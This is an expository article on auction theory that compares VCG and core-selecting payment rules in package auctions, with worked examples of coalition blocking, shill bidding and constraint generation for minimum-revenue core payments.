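# Core-Selecting and VCG Payments: How Each Divides Surplus Among Coalitions

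## Coalitions, the core and VCG payments

When several parties create value by trading or working together, they need a rule for dividing it. VCG payments and core-selecting payments are two such rules from auction theory. Under VCG payments, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others, and so keeps exactly what they add to the total. Everyone's best strategy is then to report honestly what the goods are worth to them. Under a core-selecting rule, no group of participants would do better by leaving and trading among themselves, but bidders may gain by misreporting their values.

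The choice between these rules comes up mostly in package, or combinatorial, auctions, in which a bidder can offer one price for a set of items. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, mention that buyers have used such auctions to procure school milk programmes in Chile and bus routes in London. The accounting behind both rules comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups, and not only individuals, can achieve.

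### Cooperative games and the core

A cooperative game with transferable value consists of a finite set N of participants and a number W(S) for every coalition S, meaning any group of participants from N. The coalition value W(S) is the most that the members of S could produce or trade for by themselves, using only what they own.

"Transferable" means that the members can divide W(S) in any way they like, usually in money, so that one unit less for one member is one unit more for another. This assumption excludes some markets. Many people find payment for donated organs repugnant, for instance, and a market without side payments needs a different version of the theory. The model also assumes that people outside S cannot stop S from obtaining what it can make, as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*. W(S) is harder to define when a group's earnings depend on what its rivals do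 next.

Suppose the whole group works together and someone proposes a division of W(N), with a share xᵢ for each participant i. The division is in the core if it meets these conditions:

- the shares of all participants add up to exactly W(N);
- for every coalition S, the shares of its members add up to at least W(S).

A blocking coalition is a group S whose members together receive less than W(S), the surplus they could produce on their own. They could leave and split W(S) so that each of them is strictly better off. With n participants there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to check, which is 7 for three participants and 1,023 for ten.

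*Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives an example with a senior partner, Mary, and two juniors, Peter and Paul. Alone, Mary can earn 50 and each junior 10. Mary and either junior can earn 90 together, the two juniors 25, and all three 135. In a core division, Mary must get at least 50, or she would leave to work alone. She can get at most 110, because the juniors would leave together if they had less than 25 between them. Every figure from 50 to 110 appears in some core division, so the core only loosely constrains what Mary should earn.

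If the full partnership earns 101 instead of 135 and nothing else changes, the core is empty. The pairs must still receive at least 90, 90 and 25, or 205 in all. Each partner belongs to two pairs, so adding the pairs' payments counts each partner's share twice, and the three shares must total at least 102.5. The partnership has only 101, so under any division some pair would gain by leaving. Yet staying together is efficient, because the best breakup, with Mary and one junior in one firm and the other junior alone, earns only 100.

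Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently proved how large W(N) must be for the core to be non-empty. Serrano describes their condition in terms of time. Each participant divides one unit of time among the coalitions they belong to, and all members of a coalition give it the same fraction. A coalition that works for some fraction of the time produces that fraction of its value. The core is non-empty exactly when no such schedule produces a total value greater than W(N). Game theorists call a game that meets this condition balanced.

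In the partnership, the troublesome timetable has every pair working half the time. Mary spends half her time with Peter and half with Paul, and the juniors spend their remaining halves together. That makes 45 + 45 + 12.5 = 102.5, the same threshold as before. A plain breakup into separate firms is a special case, in which each person spends all their time in one group, and this is why comparing 101 with 100 gave no warning of the problem. Nor does anyone have to search through infinitely many timetables. For a given number of participants, a finite list of them is enough, as *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) explains, so the whole test comes down to a finite set of linear inequalities. (When a game fails the test, one fallback is the least core, the set of divisions that make the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible.)

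The idea of the core is much older than the theorem. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined traders who could withdraw from a market outcome they disliked and "recontract" among themselves, and he studied which settlements would survive this. Donald Gillies and Shapley made the core a solution concept in its own right in the 1950s. It is best read as a prediction that people with unlimited time and freedom to strike deals will abandon any division outside the core. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites 1976 experiments by Berl, McKelvey, Ordeshook and Winer in which subjects bargained without any formal procedure and the results supported that prediction.

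Ausubel and Milgrom give another reason to care about the core, one closer to a seller's concerns. In their model, rival brokers hire teams of participants, collect the value each team creates and pay its members wages. In a competitive equilibrium no broker loses money, so the wages cannot add up to more than the value available. No broker can profit by hiring away a team either, so every coalition earns at least its value. These are the core conditions, with wages in place of shares. On this argument, competition would not sustain a payment outside the core.

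A core division is not necessarily fair. Economists who want a single figure with some claim to fairness often use the Shapley value, which Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. It equals the value a participant adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Mary adds 50 if she joins first, 80 if second and 110 if last, so her Shapley value in the partnership worth 135 is 80.

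### An auction as a cooperative game

A package auction can be treated as a cooperative game if the seller counts as a participant. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, models one seller, who places no value on keeping the items, and any finite number of buyers. Each buyer has a value for every package of items. The empty package is worth zero, and adding items to a package never lowers its value. An allocation gives each item to one buyer or leaves it with the seller, and it is efficient if no other allocation has a higher sum of values.

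For a coalition S that includes the seller, W(S) is the sum of values in the best allocation of the items among the buyers in S. Without the seller, a coalition has nothing to trade, so W(S) is zero. The total W(N) is the value of the efficient allocation. None of these numbers depends on prices, since a payment only moves value from a buyer to the seller.

This structure rules out the problem Mary's partnership had at 101. If the seller gets all of W(N) and every buyer gets nothing, no coalition can block. A coalition that includes the seller already has W(N), and no selection of the buyers could generate more than that. A coalition without the seller has zero, which is all it could make alone. The core of a one-seller auction therefore always contains at least this division. It is unattractive to buyers because every winner pays the full value of what it wins.

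The same construction works for divisible goods. Csáji and Csercsik (2026), in *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks*, apply it to gas pipelines, with an auctioneer who holds all the transport capacity. They find each coalition's value by solving a linear program that routes gas to its members and subtracts the cost of buying and moving the gas.

An auctioneer sees bidders' bids, not their values. The reported core is calculated from the bids, and the true core from what the goods are worth to the bidders. The two coincide if everybody bids honestly. When some bidders misreport, a division of the surplus can be in the reported core even though the members of some coalition could do better by trading among themselves.

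### VCG payments

The search for payments that make honesty worthwhile began with Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Vickrey started with a public marketing agency that needs truthful reports of supply and demand from traders who have good reason to misstate them. His scheme worked in theory, but it paid suppliers more than it collected from purchasers, and he doubted that the subsidy could be justified. He had a more promising scheme for a single indivisible object, which was to sell it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid.

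Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, addressed the related problem of people understating how much they want a public good in order to pay less for it. In his system, each person faces a marginal price equal to the cost of supply minus what everyone else has declared they would pay, so no one can shift their own price schedule by what they declare. Ausubel and Milgrom credit the public-goods design jointly to Clarke and to Groves (1973, *Incentives in Teams*). Later writers combined this design with Vickrey's auction into a mechanism that works for any mix of items.

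The VCG mechanism for an auction runs as follows. Every bidder reports a value for each package. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and then charges each bidder i

pᵢ = W(N without i) − (value of the other bidders' packages in the chosen allocation).

The first term is the most the others could have achieved without i. Subtracting what they achieve with i present gives the loss i causes them. With one item and bids of 10 and 8, the other bidder would have 8 without the winner and has nothing with the winner present, so the winner pays 8, as in Vickrey's rule. A bidder who wins nothing and whose absence would not change the outcome pays zero.

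A bidder's payoff is the value of its package minus this payment. Write that out, and the value of i's package combines with the value of everyone else's to make W(N). What remains is

payoff of i = W(N) − W(N without i).

The right-hand side is i's marginal contribution, mᵢ, which is the total value with i present minus the total value without i. So VCG payments leave each bidder a payoff equal to their marginal contribution. The seller receives the sum of the payments, which equals W(N) minus the sum of all the bidders' marginal contributions. No payment is negative, because the other bidders could still have won the same packages if i had been absent. The seller's revenue can therefore be zero but never negative.

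Having a seller to take the remainder matters. In the partnership worth 135, Mary's marginal contribution is 110 and each of the two juniors' is 45. These contributions sum to 200, and there is no seller to cover the difference of 65.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under VCG, meaning that no other report does better for a bidder, whatever the other bidders report. Ausubel and Milgrom prove this by substituting the payment formula into bidder i's payoff, which becomes i's true value for its package, plus the others' reported values for theirs, minus W(N without i). The last term depends only on the other bidders' reports, so i cannot change it. If i reports honestly, the auctioneer maximises the sum of the first two terms. If i reports anything else, the auctioneer maximises a different sum, and the resulting allocation gives i at most the same payoff.

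The proof assumes that each bidder's value depends only on its own estimate, not on what its rivals know, and that a bidder cares only about value minus payment and can afford to bid its value. Real bidders may not satisfy these assumptions. Ausubel and Milgrom show how a budget limit breaks the result. Bidder A values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion but can bid no more than $1.2 billion. Bidder B offers $800 million for one licence. If a third bidder offers nothing, A does best to win both licences, which requires bidding less than $400 million for a single licence. If the third bidder offers $1.1 billion for one licence, A can win only by bidding more than $800 million for a single licence. No bid for a single licence works in both cases, even though A would pay only $800 million in either.

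Where the assumptions hold, an auctioneer who wants prices other than VCG prices has to give up at least one of three properties: dominant-strategy truthfulness, efficient allocation and zero payments by losing bidders. Green and Laffont (1979) and Holmström (1979) proved, under fairly weak conditions on the range of possible values, that no other rule based on direct reports combines all three.

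### Two local bidders and a global bidder

A seller has two items, A and B. A local bidder, L1, bids 48 for item A and has no use for B. Another local bidder, L2, bids 40 for item B and has no use for A. A global bidder, G, bids 60 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. Auction theorists call this arrangement the local-local-global model. Take the bids to be honest for now. The coalition values are:

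| Coalition | Best use of the items | W |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Keep both | 0 |
| Seller, L1 | A to L1 | 48 |
| Seller, L2 | B to L2 | 40 |
| Seller, G | Both to G | 60 |
| Seller, L1, L2 | A to L1, B to L2 | 88 |
| Seller, L1, G | Both to G | 60 |
| Seller, L2, G | Both to G | 60 |
| Seller, L1, L2, G | A to L1, B to L2 | 88 |
| Any group without the seller | Nothing to trade | 0 |

The efficient allocation gives each local bidder the item it wants, for a total value of 88. Without L1, the other bidders' highest total value would be 60, from giving both items to G. With L1 present, their total is only L2's 40, so L1 pays 60 − 40 = 20. By the same reasoning, L2 pays 60 − 48 = 12. G wins nothing and pays nothing, since the total would still be 88 without it.

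L1 keeps 48 − 20 = 28 and L2 keeps 40 − 12 = 28. Their payoffs are equal despite their unequal bids because their marginal contributions are equal. If either local bidder drops out, the items go to G and the total falls from 88 to 60.

L1 cannot do better than bid its true value of 48. Any bid above 20 wins item A at a price of 20, so L1 gains nothing by shading its bid to 30 or by exaggerating. A bid below 20 brings the local total under 60, so G takes both items and L1 forgoes a profit of 28. If item A were worth only 15 to L1, an honest bid would lose, which is better for L1 than paying 20 for the item.

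The seller collects 20 + 12 = 32, which equals W(N) minus the bidders' marginal contributions, 88 − 28 − 28 − 0. G gets nothing, so the seller and G together have 32. They could make 60 by trading with each other, so they block the VCG outcome.

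## Proofs of when VCG payments fall outside the core

L1 and L2 each keep 28 under VCG, but no core division leaves them more than 28 in total, so the seller and G can block the VCG outcome. Either local bidder could keep 28 in some core division, but no core division lets both do so. We can prove briefly that this is the reason whenever VCG payments fall outside the core.

### The most a bidder can keep

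Take any core division and any bidder i. The other participants, including the seller, must together receive at least W(N without i), because otherwise they would trade without i. All the shares add up to W(N). That leaves i with at most

W(N) − W(N without i) = mᵢ,

which is i's marginal contribution and also its VCG payoff.

One core division gives mᵢ to bidder i, W(N without i) to the seller and nothing to the other bidders. A coalition of the seller and any bidders other than i can make at most W(N without i), which the seller already has. A coalition that includes both the seller and i already has all of W(N). So no coalition can block this division, and VCG gives every bidder its highest payoff in the core, as Ausubel and Milgrom prove.

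Sometimes a single core division gives all bidders these maximum payoffs. That division is the VCG outcome, and no bidder prefers any other core division. Otherwise, the VCG outcome is outside the core. Every core division then gives each bidder at most its VCG payoff and gives at least one bidder less, so VCG revenue is below the lowest revenue in the core.

In the running example, G's marginal contribution is zero, so G gets nothing in any core division. The seller must therefore receive the whole 60 that the seller and G could make together, not 32.

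The shortfall can be as large as the entire price. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine an auction of two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 offers $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while bidders 2 and 3 each offer $2 billion for one licence. The licences go to bidders 2 and 3. If bidder 2 had stayed away, the others could have achieved a value of $2 billion. With bidder 2 present they still achieve $2 billion, since bidder 3 has a licence. Bidder 2 costs the others nothing and pays nothing, and the same goes for bidder 3. The seller gets zero, although three bidders would each have paid up to $2 billion for the pair sold as one lot. The lowest core revenue here is $2 billion. (Some winners in a US spectrum auction of 2016–17 paid nothing either.)

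Each of these prices makes sense if the other winner's bid stays fixed. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which a publisher tells advertisers how low they could have bid. Two ads win a commercial break against a third. Either could have bid almost nothing and still won, because the other's bid was enough to beat the third ad. If both bid that low in the next auction, they lose.

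A VCG outcome can be in the core even if the seller earns nothing, provided the seller could not do better with some group of bidders. Maniyar considers three identical licences and two buyers who want one each, at values of 10 and 8. Both pay nothing under VCG, and no coalition can object because nobody wants the third licence.

### When buyers are substitutes

The exact condition follows from the core inequalities. Leave out a group T of buyers and look at the seller and everyone else. Under VCG, these remaining participants hold W(N) minus the marginal contributions of the members of T. Alone, they could make W(N without T). They have no reason to leave if

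W(N) − W(N without T) ≥ the sum of mᵢ over the members of T.

Buyers are substitutes when removing any group of them reduces total surplus by at least the sum of the reductions from removing each member alone. Coalitions without the seller never block, so the VCG outcome is in the core exactly when buyers are substitutes.

Bikhchandani and Ostroy (2002) derived this equivalence in *The package assignment model*, using linear programming, and stated it in terms of prices. Their prices may differ from buyer to buyer, and the price of a package need not be the sum of its items' prices. In a later summary, *Duality in Combinatorial Auctions*, they explain that such prices can both clear the market and leave every buyer with its marginal contribution if and only if buyers are substitutes.

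L1 and L2 fail the test. Removing either one lowers total surplus by 28, so the two separate losses add up to 56. Removing both lowers it by only 28, because neither local bidder can outbid G alone, and G therefore wins the items whether one or both are removed.

The inequality also describes the incentive to merge. If the buyers in T merged into one bidder with the same values, they would keep W(N) − W(N without T) under VCG. As separate bidders they keep the sum of their marginal contributions. No group loses by merging when buyers are substitutes, but when they are not, some group earns more as separate bidders, even if a merger would create value. In the $2 billion example, bidders 2 and 3 pay nothing and have a combined profit of $4 billion. If they merged and made the pair worth $4 billion plus X, they would pay the $2 billion that bidder 1 offers, so, as Ausubel and Milgrom point out,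 the merger is profitable only if X exceeds $2 billion.

Whether buyers are substitutes depends on who takes part. Suppose two more local bidders join the running example, one bidding 48 for item A and the other 40 for item B. Removing any one bidder would no longer lower the total value, so every bidder's marginal contribution is zero. The winners pay 48 and 40, the seller collects the full 88, and the outcome is in the core, even though G still wants only the pair. Without the two new bidders, the seller collects 32.

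An auctioneer who does not know which bidders will appear needs a stronger condition, bidder-submodularity, which means that a bidder never adds more value to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the VCG outcome is in the core for every possible set of participants exactly when W has this property. The running example violates it, because L2 adds nothing to a coalition of the seller and G but adds 28 once L1 has joined them. Similarly, in procurement, according to *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018), VCG is in the core for any set of bids exactly when an extra supplier reduces the buyer's total cost less when there are already more suppliers.

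### Substitutes among goods

Whether buyers are substitutes depends on the total value with and without certain buyers, while whether goods are substitutes depends on one bidder's tastes. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one item never makes the bidder want less of another. They are not substitutes for G. At a price of 25 for each item, G would buy both, but if the price of item A rose to 40, G would buy neither, even though the price of item B had not changed.

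An auctioneer is more likely to know something about bidders' preferences than about W, so it helps to connect the two. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if goods are substitutes for every bidder, W is bidder-submodular. The VCG outcome is then in the core for any set of participating bidders.

The argument, roughly, starts from the premise that if goods are substitutes for each member of a coalition, they are substitutes for the coalition as a whole. When a new member joins and takes some items, this affects the others like a rise in the price of those items, so they value the remaining items more. Goods are therefore scarcer in a larger coalition. A newcomer's contribution is the value of its package minus what the package was worth to the others. The amount subtracted rises as the coalition grows, so the contribution falls.

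The converse depends on which other bidders are possible. Suppose they include additive bidders, who value a package at the sum of their values for the items in it. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if any possible bidder violates the substitutes condition, then additive rivals can be chosen so that VCG payments fall outside the core, and they show how to choose them. Their theorem covers auctions with one unit of each item and at least four possible bidders.

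To illustrate the construction, suppose G values the pair at 60. At item prices of 30 each, G is indifferent between buying both items and buying neither. Now suppose there are two more bidders: H, who values each item at 30, and K, who values item A at 40 and B at nothing. The best allocation gives A to K and B to H, for a total of 70. If either H or K left, the total would fall to 60, so each has a marginal contribution of 10. VCG therefore leaves the seller with 50 and G with nothing. The seller and G could make 60 together, so they block. H and K have ordinary preferences, so G's preference for the pair is enough to put the VCG payments outside the core.

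The larger auction with four local bidders shows that buyers can be substitutes even when goods are not substitutes for every bidder. Ausubel and Milgrom accept that such cases exist but think they can mislead, because an auctioneer seldom knows the full set of bids in advance. If bidders may report any values from a reasonably large set, VCG payments are sure to be in the core only if goods are substitutes for each bidder. Bikhchandani and Ostroy likewise call this condition "almost necessary" for buyers to be substitutes. Complements cause problems in ordinary markets too. Ausubel and Milgrom cite a result of Milgrom's that the same condition determines whether competitive prices for individual items are sure to exist.

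The substitutes condition is also stricter than it may look. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) distinguishes it from two weaker conditions. A bidder sees no complements if two packages together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. A bidder has decreasing marginal values if an item adds less the more items the bidder already holds. Substitutes preferences imply decreasing marginal values, which in turn imply no complements, but neither implication holds in reverse. Substitutes preferences form a set of measure zero within the preferences with decreasing marginal values. Decreasing marginal values alone therefore do not guarantee that VCG payments fall in the core.

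### Falling revenue, colluding losers and false names

Under VCG, adding a bidder can lower the seller's revenue, even though a seller normally expects to gain from more competition. In the $2 billion example without bidder 3, bidders 1 and 2 each offer $2 billion, one of them wins, and the seller collects $2 billion. When bidder 3 also offers $2 billion, revenue falls to zero.

The running example shows how this happens as a bid rises. Keep L1's bid at 48 and G's at 60, and vary L2's bid for item B:

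| L2's bid | Winner | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G | 48 |
| 10 | G | 58 |
| 20 | L1 and L2 | 52 |
| 40 | L1 and L2 | 32 |
| 60 | L1 and L2 | 12 |

If L2 bids up to 12, it loses but raises the price G pays. Above 12, the local bidders win, and L2 pays 12 however much it bids. L1 pays 60 minus L2's bid, so each unit L2 adds to its bid lowers the seller's revenue by one unit. At L2's truthful bid of 40, the seller would earn 16 more by excluding L2.

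Other truthful auctions share this defect. *Revenue Monotonicity in Deterministic, Dominant-Strategy Combinatorial Auctions* (Rastegari, Condon and Leyton-Brown, 2009) finds that dropping a bidder can raise revenue in a broad class of deterministic auctions where honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Roughly, these are auctions that never exclude a loser who could have won something without hurting the winners.

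Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if goods are substitutes for every bidder, adding a bidder never lowers VCG revenue or raises the existing bidders' profits. But revenue can fall when someone bids more, contrary to what they suggest. Hartline (2026) shows this in *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* with markets where each buyer wants only one item. Suppose two buyers each value item 1 at $1 and have no use for item 2. One wins item 1 and pays $1. If one buyer's value for item 2 then rises to $1, that buyer takes item 2, the other takes item 1, and revenue drops to zero because they no longer compete for item 1. This outcome is in the core, so no coalition has a reason to leave. Hartline finds that revenue can fall in the same way if the seller charges the highest market-clearing prices instead.

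Low prices for joint winners also give losing bidders a reason to collude. Ausubel and Milgrom (2001), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, give an example suggested by Jeremy Bulow. In an auction of two items, two bidders each value a single item at 5, and a third values the pair at 20. With honest bids, the third bidder wins and pays 10. If the two small bidders each raise their bid to 100, they win one item each and pay nothing. Each makes a profit of 5, the seller loses 10 in revenue, and the items go to bidders who value them at 10 in total instead of the one who values them at 20.

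The small bidders must trust each other to follow the plan. If one bids 5 after all, the other wins but pays 15 for an item worth 5. But the partner who backs out gains nothing, since it would have won its item free anyway. Two bids of 100 therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither small bidder can do better by changing only its own bid. The success of this joint plan does not contradict the dominant-strategy property, which only rules out gains from one bidder deviating alone from truthful bidding.

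A single bidder can do the same without a partner by bidding under two names. Ausubel and Milgrom consider a bidder who values one licence at $0.5 billion and two at $1 billion, against a rival who offers $2 billion for the pair. The bidder loses if it bids its true values, but if it registers as two companies that each offer $2 billion for one licence, it wins both and pays nothing. This is called shill bidding, or false-name bidding. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara first analysed it for internet auctions, where an extra identity may require only an email address.

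Substitutes rule this out because of how VCG sets prices. Each false name pays at least the value its items would add for the genuine rivals, since the auctioneer could have given the items to them. If the goods are substitutes for the rivals, the values that several items would add separately sum to at least the value they would add together. The false names therefore pay, in total, at least what the bidder would have paid for everything under its own name. The second step fails for the rival in the licence example because one licence adds nothing to its value, but two add $2 billion.

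The argument requires marginal values to decrease for the rivals as a group. Lehmann and colleagues give an example in which false names are profitable even though every bidder has decreasing marginal values. This disproves an earlier claim that false names are never profitable when no bidder sees complements. Substitutes preferences avoid the problem because if every bidder in a group has them, the group does too.

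Ausubel and Milgrom consider auctions with one unit of each item, where the possible bidders include additive ones. They prove that the same substitutes condition is necessary and sufficient for three guarantees: adding a bidder never lowers the seller's revenue, losing bidders never profit by colluding, and no bidder profits by using false names. All the paradoxes in their $2 billion example disappear if bidder 1 will pay $1 billion for each licence instead of $2 billion for the pair only. Bidders 2 and 3 then pay $1 billion each.

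The manipulations in these theorems are possible, but a manipulator needs to know quite a lot to carry them out. Had the rival in the shill example offered $3 billion for the pair, the two false names would have paid $1 billion each, for a total of $2 billion on licences worth $1 billion. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) studies bidders who are cautious about such losses and compare their options by their worst outcomes. If everyone bids this way, VCG still achieves the highest possible total value, whatever the bidders' preferences and even when they can use false names. This result concerns efficiency and gives a seller little assurance about revenue.

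### When participants can also sell

The results so far assume that the seller owns all the goods. Many auctions now also move goods, such as spectrum or fishing rights, between participants. Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, show that the substitutes condition is no longer central in these auctions. They focus on VCG because Goeree and Lien proved that no other incentive-compatible auction can guarantee outcomes in the true core. In Rostek and Yoder's model, goods are divisible, and a bidder who sells a good receives a negative quantity of it.

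VCG can leave the core in this setting even with only one good, where complements are impossible. An auctioneer has one unit. Bidders 1 and 2 each value a quantity q at 4q − q²/2, and bidder 3 values it at 2q − q²/2. In the efficient outcome, bidders 1 and 2 get one unit each, and bidder 3 supplies the second unit at a cost of 2.5. The total value is 3.5 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 4.5. Removing any one bidder lowers the total to 3.75, so each bidder receives its marginal contribution of 0.75 and the auctioneer keeps 2.25. Bidder 1 and the auctioneer together get 3, but they could make 3.5 by trading the auctioneer's unit between themselves.

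The loss arises because bidders 1 and 2 pay 2.75 each, while bidder 3 receives 3.25 for the unit it gives up. The auctioneer subsidises that trade by 0.5, and would do better to sell its own unit to bidder 1 and not trade with the others. A buyer and a seller are complements in the coalition values because each adds more value to a coalition when the other is there to trade with.

Bidders could now trade without the auctioneer, so coalitions of bidders alone no longer have a value of zero. Rostek and Yoder prove that these coalitions still never block the VCG outcome. The auctioneer alone can block it, because revenue is negative when subsidies exceed receipts. Rostek and Yoder mostly set that case aside and ask whether the auctioneer could do better with some of the bidders.

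Whether VCG payments are in the core depends on how different the bidders are. Rostek and Yoder prove that VCG payments are in the core if the bidders have no gains from trading with each other before the auction and substitute between goods along the same lines. Formally, the second condition is that the matrices of second derivatives of their valuations commute, so there is a set of packages whose values are independent of one another for every bidder. With spectrum in Los Angeles and Chicago, the packages might be a licence covering both cities and a contract to swap capacity in one for capacity in the other. VCG payments can be in the core even if one bidder regards the two cities as complements and another regards them as substitutes, as long as both value total coverage independently of how it is split between the cities.

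VCG payments can fall outside the core even when the goods are substitutes for every bidder. In another example, there are two such goods and three bidders, who have no gains from trade before the auction. The auctioneer then offers one unit of the first good. Because the bidders substitute between the goods in different ways, the new supply makes it efficient for them to exchange the second good too, and the auctioneer's subsidy to that exchange puts the VCG payments outside the core.

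Similarity is also close to necessary. For any bidder preferences over goods, there is some starting allocation and some set of participants for which VCG payments fall outside the core. If the starting allocation is inefficient, this also happens for some quantity for sale. The risk is therefore greatest when the auction's main purpose is to correct a poor existing allocation, as when a government moves spectrum from television stations to mobile networks. The risk is lower when most of the gains come from new supply and the bidders make similar trade-offs between the goods.

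## How core payments are computed

When VCG payments fall outside the core, an auctioneer who wants no coalition to object has to raise some of the winners' payments enough to satisfy the core inequalities. The auctioneer has only the bids, so all the calculations here use the reported core.

### Bounds on what groups of winners pay

Take a coalition S made up of the seller and some of the bidders. The seller holds all the payments, and each winner in S holds its bid for the package it won minus what it pays. S has no reason to leave if these amounts add up to at least W(S). A payment by a winner inside S enters the sum twice, as income for the seller and as a cost to the winner, so it cancels. That leaves a lower bound on what the winners outside S pay:

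payments by winners outside S ≥ W(S) − (the bids of S's members for the packages they won).

*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) interprets core prices as "group VCG prices", meaning that any set of winners must jointly pay at least the loss it causes everyone else. For a single winner, this minimum is its VCG payment. No winner can pay more than its bid.

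In the running example, L1 must pay at least 20 and L2 at least 12. Together they must pay at least 60, because G would pay that for the pair. L1 can pay at most its bid of 48, and L2 at most its bid of 40. The VCG payments meet both individual minimums but total 28 less than the joint minimum.

Adding a loser to a coalition can only raise its bound, so one bound for each group of winners is enough. With 30 winners, there are still more than a billion bounds, and the auctioneer would have to solve a separate allocation problem to compute each one.

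### Constraint generation

Most of these bounds never affect the answer, because satisfying a few strict ones satisfies the rest. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, therefore start with almost none and add a bound only when the current payments violate it. Operations researchers call this constraint generation, and have used it since the 1950s on problems such as finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman. For core payments, it works as follows:

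1. Find the allocation with the highest total bid. This fixes the winners and their packages, and only the payments change from here on.
2. Solve the allocation problem again without each winner in turn, which gives the VCG payments. Start from these.
3. Work out each winner's current payoff, which is its bid for the package it won minus its current payment. Subtract that payoff from all of the winner's bids. Leave the losers' bids as they are.
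4. Solve the allocation problem with the reduced bids. If the best total equals the current total payment, stop. If it is higher, the bidders who receive items in this new allocation, together with the seller, are the coalition with the most to gain by leaving.
5. Add that coalition's bound to the list.
6. Find the payments with the lowest total that satisfy every bound on the list and lie between each winner's VCG payment and its bid. Go back to step 3.

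Step 3 subtracts each winner's current payoff from its bid because a winner would join another coalition only if it kept at least that payoff, so it can offer the seller only the remainder. If the auctioneer used the full bids, it would overstate what the coalition could offer and charge the winners too much. The best total in step 4 can never be lower than the current total payment, since the existing winners could keep their packages and pay what they pay now. The search must end because there are finitely many coalitions and paying the full bids would satisfy every bound.

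In the running example, the search starts at payments of 20 and 12. L1 and L2 each have a payoff of 28, so their bids fall to 20 and 12, while G's bid stays at 60. The best allocation now gives both items to G for 60, which exceeds the current total payment of 32. The auctioneer adds the bound that L1 and L2 must together pay at least 60. When they pay the lowest total that satisfies this bound, their reduced bids also sum to 60, so G can no longer offer more and the search ends.

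Day and Raghavan give an example that takes two rounds. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win items A, B and C with bids of 20 each. Bidder 4 offers 28 for A and B, bidder 5 offers 26 for A and C, and three more losing bidders each offer 10 for a single item. Under VCG, each winner pays 10, for a total of 30.

| Current payments | Most violated coalition, with the seller | Its best offer | Bound added |
|---|---|---|---|
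| 10, 10, 10 | Bidders 3 and 4 | 38 | Bidders 1 and 2 pay at least 28 |
| 14, 14, 10 | Bidders 2 and 5 | 40 | Bidders 1 and 3 pay at least 26 |
| 16, 12, 10 | None | 38 | None |

The total stays at 38 after the second bound is added. Bidder 1's payment counts toward both bounds, so raising it to 16 and reducing bidder 2's to 12 keeps the total as low as possible.

### Why the total is as low as possible

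The minimum-revenue core is the set of core payments with the lowest total. Day and Raghavan justify choosing from this set on the grounds that it limits bidders' incentive to misreport. They prove that if the other bids stay fixed, a bidder can gain at most its core payment minus its VCG payment by misreporting. The VCG payments do not depend on which core point the auctioneer picks, so the sum of these maximum gains is smallest when total payments are smallest.

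An auctioneer could instead minimise the largest amount by which any winner's payment exceeds its VCG payment. In the three-item example, the payments would then be 14, 14 and 12, so that nobody pays more than 4 above VCG. These payments total 40, but the winners could reduce the total to 38 by colluding. If they arranged their bids to produce payments of 16, 12 and 10, bidders 2 and 3 could each secretly pay bidder 1 one unit. Bidder 1 would be no worse off, and the other two would each save one unit. After these side payments, bidders 1 and 2 would have paid only 27 for items that bidder 4 would buy for 28, so the outcome would not be in the core. Minimising the total removes the reason for this kind of collusion, although it can leave some winners with no payoff.

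### Picking one point

The minimum-revenue core often contains many points. In the running example, it runs from payments of 20 by L1 and 40 by L2 to payments of 48 and 12. Day and Raghavan's original tie-break makes the largest increase above VCG as small as possible, but this does not always leave a single answer. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, use squared distances instead. Let qᵢ be winner i's VCG payment and r the lowest total found in step 6. The auctioneer then solves a quadratic programme:

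minimise the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² over all winners, subject to the listed bounds and to total payments of exactly r.

Squared distance from a fixed point has only one minimum on a convex set with flat sides, so the payments are unique. This method is called the VCG-nearest rule, or the quadratic rule. L1 and L2 must together pay 28 more than their VCG payments, and the sum of the squared increases is smallest when each pays 14 more, so L1 pays 34 and L2 pays 26. Day and Raghavan report in *Computing Core Payments in Combinatorial Auctions* that the British telecoms regulator Ofcom tested the method and chose the quadratic version for spectrum auctions expected in 2008.

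In every round, the auctioneer solves the linear programme to find the lowest total payment in the core, then solves the second programme to find the point nearest to VCG with that total. The first step is needed because, as Prasad and colleagues point out, the core point nearest to VCG may lie outside the minimum-revenue core. In the three-item example, the nearest core point has payments of about 14.67, 13.33 and 11.33, which add up to 39.33, when 38 would be enough.

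### The ascending proxy auction

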